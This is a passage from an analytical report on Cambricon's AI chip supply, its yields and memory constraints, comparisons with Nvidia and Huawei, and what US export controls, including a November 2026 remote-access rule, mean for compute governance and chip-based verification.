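Tom's Hardware cites Bloomberg's figure of about 20% for the yield of Cambricon's largest chips. Raising it to 40% would double Cambricon's supply from the same number of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. The 20% figure is not certain. TrendForce gives a yield of about 20% for SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes and describes N+2 as the most stable advanced process in China. Both accounts could be right, because large chips are more likely to contain a defect and so have lower yields than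 small ones on the same process.

Cambricon also has to compete for wafers. Huawei uses SMIC's advanced processes for both AI chips and phones, and TrendForce also lists Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller chip designers as customers for SMIC's N+2 process. Restrictions on imported equipment and spare parts leave SMIC little room to expand. Cambricon seems to be buying much of its growing stockpile on credit. Its notes payable, formal promises to pay suppliers later, rose from 351 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 4.97 billion in September 2026, according to 中国证券报.

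High-bandwidth memory may be even harder to get. South Korean companies dominate its production, and the US has controlled its export to China since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and XMC, can supply enough in 2026 for about 240,000 Huawei chips with 96 GB each. Cambricon's 222,000 chips, at 80 GB each, would need about three quarters of that amount. Unless it has large stocks of foreign memory, Cambricon must compete with Huawei, a much bigger company, for a supply too small for both.

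Huawei has partly worked around the shortage. About half of its 2026 chips probably use slower memory that is easier to get. It designed them for the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's input, because memory bandwidth matters less there. Cambricon could in principle do the same, but it would need a new chip.

### Software and training

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, either directly or through libraries that depend on it. CUDA code doesn't run on a Cambricon chip without changes. A company that switches has to replace the routines that do the heavy arithmetic, check that its models still give the same results, and retune everything for the new chip's memory and links. It does most of this work only once, however many chips it buys, so switching makes most sense for very large buyers. Cambricon's early sales fit this pattern, with its largest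 customer accounting for 79% of revenue in 2024. Epoch AI cites reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year.

Some Chinese suppliers offer translation layers that run CUDA code on their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* gives Baidu's chip unit as an example, but warns that competing Chinese platforms could split developers' efforts. A company that has moved its software to Cambricon would have to do much of that work again to use Huawei's chips.

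Huawei's Ascend 910C suggests how much speed a buyer can lose in practice. By TPP, it has about 80% of the speed of an H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reports that researchers at DeepSeek found it performed 60% as well. Immature software probably accounts for some of the difference. Cambricon's chips may lose more or less speed than Huawei's, but if 0.26 is the right figure for the 590, 29,000 H100-equivalents is best read as an upper estimate of what Cambricon's 2025 customers got.

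Most of the evidence for Cambricon concerns inference. In August 2025 the company said it had expanded its support for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent (Fortune, 2025). This makes those models easier to run on Cambricon's chips but does not mean that anyone trained them there. Cambricon also acknowledged that only Nvidia had an absolute advantage in the market.

Public evidence of a leading model trained mainly on Cambricon chips is hard to find. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, partly because of its software. Tom's Hardware adds that China had to roll back demands to use domestic chips for training. Cambricon may have customers who train smaller models or adapt existing ones without publishing the details, but for now it is safer to count its chips as replacing Nvidia's only in inference.

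### Nvidia's sales and Huawei's output for scale

Cambricon's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $530 million, according to Yicai Global. Over nearly the same period, the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Nvidia's revenue from these chips was therefore about 4.5 times Cambricon's total revenue, even while Beijing was holding back most H200s.

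The gap in computing power was probably wider. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s, each equivalent to about one H100. At Epoch AI's price, Cambricon sold about 60,000 chips that quarter, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. Nvidia may have charged Chinese buyers more than $25,000 per chip, in which case it sold fewer chips and the gap was smaller.

Nvidia's sales to China were exceptional this quarter. H200 sales there made up less than 1% of its revenue in the previous quarter, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026), and Nvidia expects none in the next. Still, this one quarter makes Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for 2026 look too low, because 8% of a $24 billion market is only $1.9 billion for the whole year. Chinese sales matter far less to Nvidia than to its Chinese rivals. Its worldwide data-centre revenue for the quarter was $107.6 billion, about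 200 times Cambricon's total revenue.

Huawei is a better guide than Cambricon to what the Chinese industry as a whole can produce. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 output from the memory available to it:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory in place of HBM
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

Epoch AI then multiplies the number of chips of each type by that chip's TPP relative to an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power.

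Stockpiles and smuggling are hard to observe, and Epoch AI describes the mix of chips in its estimate as uncertain. But its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans, and even at the extremes of its estimates Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's worldwide output. The method leaves out differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI thinks the software gap makes Huawei's real position worse. Most of Nvidia's output goes to other countries, so Huawei can produce less than 4% as much and still have replaced the H20 in China.

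McGuire had reached a similar result in December 2025, while arguing that the US should keep its controls. He assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, which put its computing power below 3% of Nvidia's. In a deliberately aggressive scenario, he doubled both numbers and got about 5% for 2025 and 4% for 2026. He had underestimated Huawei's supply, since IDC counted 812,000 chips shipped in 2025, which matches the aggressive scenario. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's chips are so much faster. Epoch AI's similar result is only partly independent of his, because both multiply chip counts by rated speeds.

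Cambricon will likely sell 222,000 Siyuan chips in 2026, or about 58,000 H100-equivalents if nearly all are 590s. That computing power is twice its 2025 figure, but only about a fifteenth of Huawei's output and 0.25% of Nvidia's.

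## What the record means for compute governance

Cambricon's chips provide a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. They still matter for compute governance because US rules work mainly through chips that American companies sell, and a growing share of Chinese buyers' spending goes to companies that sell to them without seeking US approval.

### Which properties of hardware survive

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control hardware more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy and share. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can withhold them from a particular user. Computing power is quantifiable, so officials can set limits and check them. The supply chain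 is also concentrated, with a few companies controlling steps such as chip design and fabrication.

| Property | Nvidia's chips | Cambricon's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large data centres are visible from outside | Also visible, and the same computing power takes more chips |
| Excludable | Washington can refuse a licence | Beijing can decide who gets them; Washington can restrict only what goes into making them |
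| Quantifiable | Nvidia publishes detailed specifications | Public figures for the Siyuan 590's speed differ by about a third |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies, mostly in the US and allied countries | A few companies, mostly in China |

Of the properties of compute that governance relies on, detectability is the least weakened by a switch to Cambricon chips. If a Siyuan 590 is worth 0.26 of an H100, it takes about 38,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s, and they use more electricity for the same work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat. But power use alone is not enough to tell AI training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often identifying AI training this way would be wrong.

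It is also still possible to deny chips to particular users, but that power now lies mostly with Beijing. Washington can make Cambricon's chips scarcer by restricting equipment, memory and access to foreign factories, but it cannot choose which Chinese companies get the finished chips. Beijing can, and it has already shown with Nvidia's H200 that it can decide how many chips a company may buy and for what purpose. If Beijing wanted to stop a dangerous AI project in China, it could direct a domestic supplier more easily than Nvidia.

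Sastry and colleagues listed "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance, because controls give their targets a reason to build a separate supply chain. Cambricon is a partial example, since it still depends on SMIC's imported machines and possibly on foreign memory.

### The arguments over the controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, wanted to keep selling to China so that developers there would stay on American technology. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him telling a podcaster in April that conceding the market "is a disservice to our country". His argument is fairly strong because a company that has moved its code from CUDA to a Chinese platform has much less reason to come back. Washington also has little leverage over a company that no longer needs American chips.

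The best reply is that Beijing does not want the chips in large numbers. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on superior Nvidia hardware. Chinese developers have also kept using American technology without legal sales. According to the same article, every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centres abroad.

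Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to keep and tighten the controls, because Chinese output, even Huawei's, is too small to replace the restricted chips. His case is strongest if Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make. In that case, each Nvidia chip sold to China gives the country computing power it could not otherwise get and takes hardly any sales from Cambricon or Huawei.

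McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, which is sensible for judging who will lead in AI but is of little use for assessing applications that need far less computing power. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models can also have dangerous capabilities. Critics could also object that controls speed up Chinese innovation. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls have this effect and very lenient ones invite evasion. The model supports moderation in general, but it cannot show whether current US controls are too strict or too lenient.

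In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) reject the use of hardware thresholds in export controls, arguing that such a strategy "can be overcome through better software". Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model did as well as leading open models on several benchmarks, and according to its documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, which were legal to export at the time.

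Tencent got more out of the H20 in several ways:

- It built the model as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text and so needs less arithmetic.
- It did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which is faster and takes less memory than 32-bit arithmetic.
- It split the model and its training data structures across many chips, and let the chips exchange data directly instead of through the server's main processor.

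Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but by total processing performance (TPP) it has only 15%. The lower figure makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also means that Tencent would have needed several times as many chips for the same work. The result shows that a good model can be trained on weak Nvidia chips with Nvidia's software, which is much easier than training one on Cambricon chips with immature software. Gupta and colleagues expected software to be China's biggest hurdle in using its own hardware.

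Since then, Washington has closed part of the gap they described. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 covered memory and link bandwidth. The January rule on the H200 (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s.

The cycle of new limits and new chips has also continued, as the paper predicted, most recently with the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered. But the paper's subtitle, *The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls*, overstates the case. American developers can use the same software techniques on better chips, so the techniques alone do not close the gap. Chinese developers would also have little reason to go to such lengths to use Grace Blackwell if weak chips were good enough.

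### What the disagreement depends on

More Nvidia sales would slow Chinese chipmaking only if they took customers away from Chinese suppliers. This was plausible in 2023, before Beijing was known to discourage purchases from Nvidia, but it is much less plausible now. Beijing wants companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, and Cambricon's chips are used mostly for inference. Under that policy, Nvidia could sell more chips without taking much of Cambricon's market.

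The effect of the protected revenue is harder to judge. Cambricon can spend its profits on better designs, software and advance payments to suppliers, but money cannot get SMIC the extreme ultraviolet machines it is barred from buying. Money might help SMIC raise its yield or Chinese toolmakers catch up, but that takes years, and experts disagree on how many. Ansari cites one assessment that describes Chinese manufacturing as "generations behind" in key areas, and another that finds some Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. For the next year or two, the limits on equipment and memory will probably matter more than revenue.

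Whether a delay is worth a lasting loss of influence depends largely on when advanced AI will matter most. If the next few years are decisive, as many supporters of the controls believe, slowing China down now is worth a lot even if Nvidia never regains the Chinese market. If the competition goes on for decades, Huang's worry about developers matters more.

Policymakers can also easily overestimate the influence Washington would keep by selling chips to China. That influence depends mainly on the threat to cut off supply, and each time Washington carries out the threat, Chinese buyers have more reason to find another supplier.

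### The November 2026 rule

The US has since tightened its controls further by targeting rented chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. It could not get around the rules by owning the chips there instead, because foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence too, according to guidance from May reported in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

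The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a CFR fellow who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, sets out the main condition. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. In H100s, the threshold is:

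12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758

That is about 95 eight-chip servers. The number is the same for the H200 because it has the same TPP, but reaching the threshold would take about 5,070 H20s.

Dividing the threshold by 16 gives a speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common for training. Training runs fall well short of a chip's peak speed. At 40% of peak, a data centre at the threshold would take about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it, according to Ansari, so the same data centre could adapt a model of that size in under four days. The rule thus leaves Chinese companies enough computing power at one site to adapt large models and run many of them, but too little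 to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

A customer could try to rent less than the threshold from each of several operators. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. It is less clear whether that covers one customer spreading a training run across unrelated companies. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though it is uncertain whether this method can keep up with the largest models.

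The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the restricted countries must also identify the end users.

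The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Some of the lost demand will probably go to Chinese chips, so the rule may help Cambricon as earlier restrictions on Nvidia did. But even the lower figure is 22 times Cambricon's likely revenue in 2026, and Cambricon already struggles to get enough wafers and memory, so it could replace only a small part of what Chinese companies stand to lose.

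### What the rule does to Chinese chip designers

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. It changes a system that BIS introduced in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that system, BIS presumes that a logic chip made on, broadly, a 16/14-nanometre process or better is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise.

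There were three ways to do that, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade press report. The designer could hold approved or authorised status, the factory could check the chip itself, or a packaging company approved by BIS could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

The last two routes are now closed to designers that are based in China or certain other countries, or have a parent company there, and to designers in the five countries that now need chip licences. This is reportedly meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up a firm in South-East Asia, splitting an AI chip into parts that are each below the transistor limit, and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan.

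The rule changes little for Cambricon, because its 2022 Entity Listing had already restricted its access to foreign factories. The rule matters more for Chinese designers that are not on the list, and for any front company that might order chips on Cambricon's behalf. It could still hurt Cambricon indirectly, because designers that lose access to foreign factories may turn to SMIC and compete with Cambricon for the same scarce wafers.

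### Verification without American chips

Governments may one day want to agree to limit AI development, and each side would then need a way to check that the other was complying. One idea is to build the checks into the chips. Software could estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a known server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A meter on the chip could count its operations and report when a training run exceeded an agreed limit.

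Software location checks are fairly close to ready, and a bill in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Meters are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started now, enough chips would have meters between 2032 and 2034. The H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a chip's owner could tamper with them.

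Software restrictions are even easier to remove. Gupta and colleagues recount that Nvidia's drivers stopped RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly until a startup called Tiny Corp published modified drivers in 2024 that allowed it.

None of these measures would cover a Cambricon chip. Washington can require Nvidia to build location checks into its chips, but it can't require that of a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers. As Cambricon and Huawei supply more of China's computing power, American monitoring would cover less of Chinese AI. Location checks could also drive Chinese buyers away from Nvidia. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about the H20's security, and checks required by the US government would give it a much stronger reason to object.

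An agreement covering Chinese chips would therefore need China's participation. China could build meters into its own chips, but other countries would have to trust them. Ansari considers it unrealistic for a state to tamper with thousands of finished chips individually. The greater danger is a change to the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run, so inspectors would need access to the design and the factory as well as the finished chips.

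Even without China's consent, other governments can use satellite images and electricity use to detect new chip factories and check whether an existing one has shut down. Published code can also reveal which chips a developer uses. Gupta and colleagues worked out from Tencent's training software alone that the company was using modern Nvidia data-centre chips. But this method depends on developers publishing their code, and it does not show how many chips they have.

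Chinese production is concentrated in a few companies, which would make inspections easier. SMIC makes chips for both Cambricon and Huawei, and CXMT and XMC are China's best prospects for domestic high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors with access to those three companies could follow much of China's output of advanced AI chips. This would work better than tracking chip designers, since new ones keep entering the market.

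To estimate the output of working chips, inspectors would need to know both the number of silicon wafers and the yield, which is the share of chips that work. An inspector who assumed a yield of 20% when it was 40% would miss half of the output. Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be a useful second check for chips that use it, because each chip needs a known amount. Neither count would include chips already in use, imported or smuggled, so an agreement would also need a declaration of existing stocks and inspections of large data centres.

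Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with current technology, so the main obstacle is political. Beijing would have to let foreigners into factories it regards as strategic, and it would surely want similar access to American data centres and to the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. Chinese chip production also might not stay concentrated at SMIC. US restrictions are part of the reason so much of it depends on SMIC, and if Chinese toolmakers catch up, other companies could open advanced factories.
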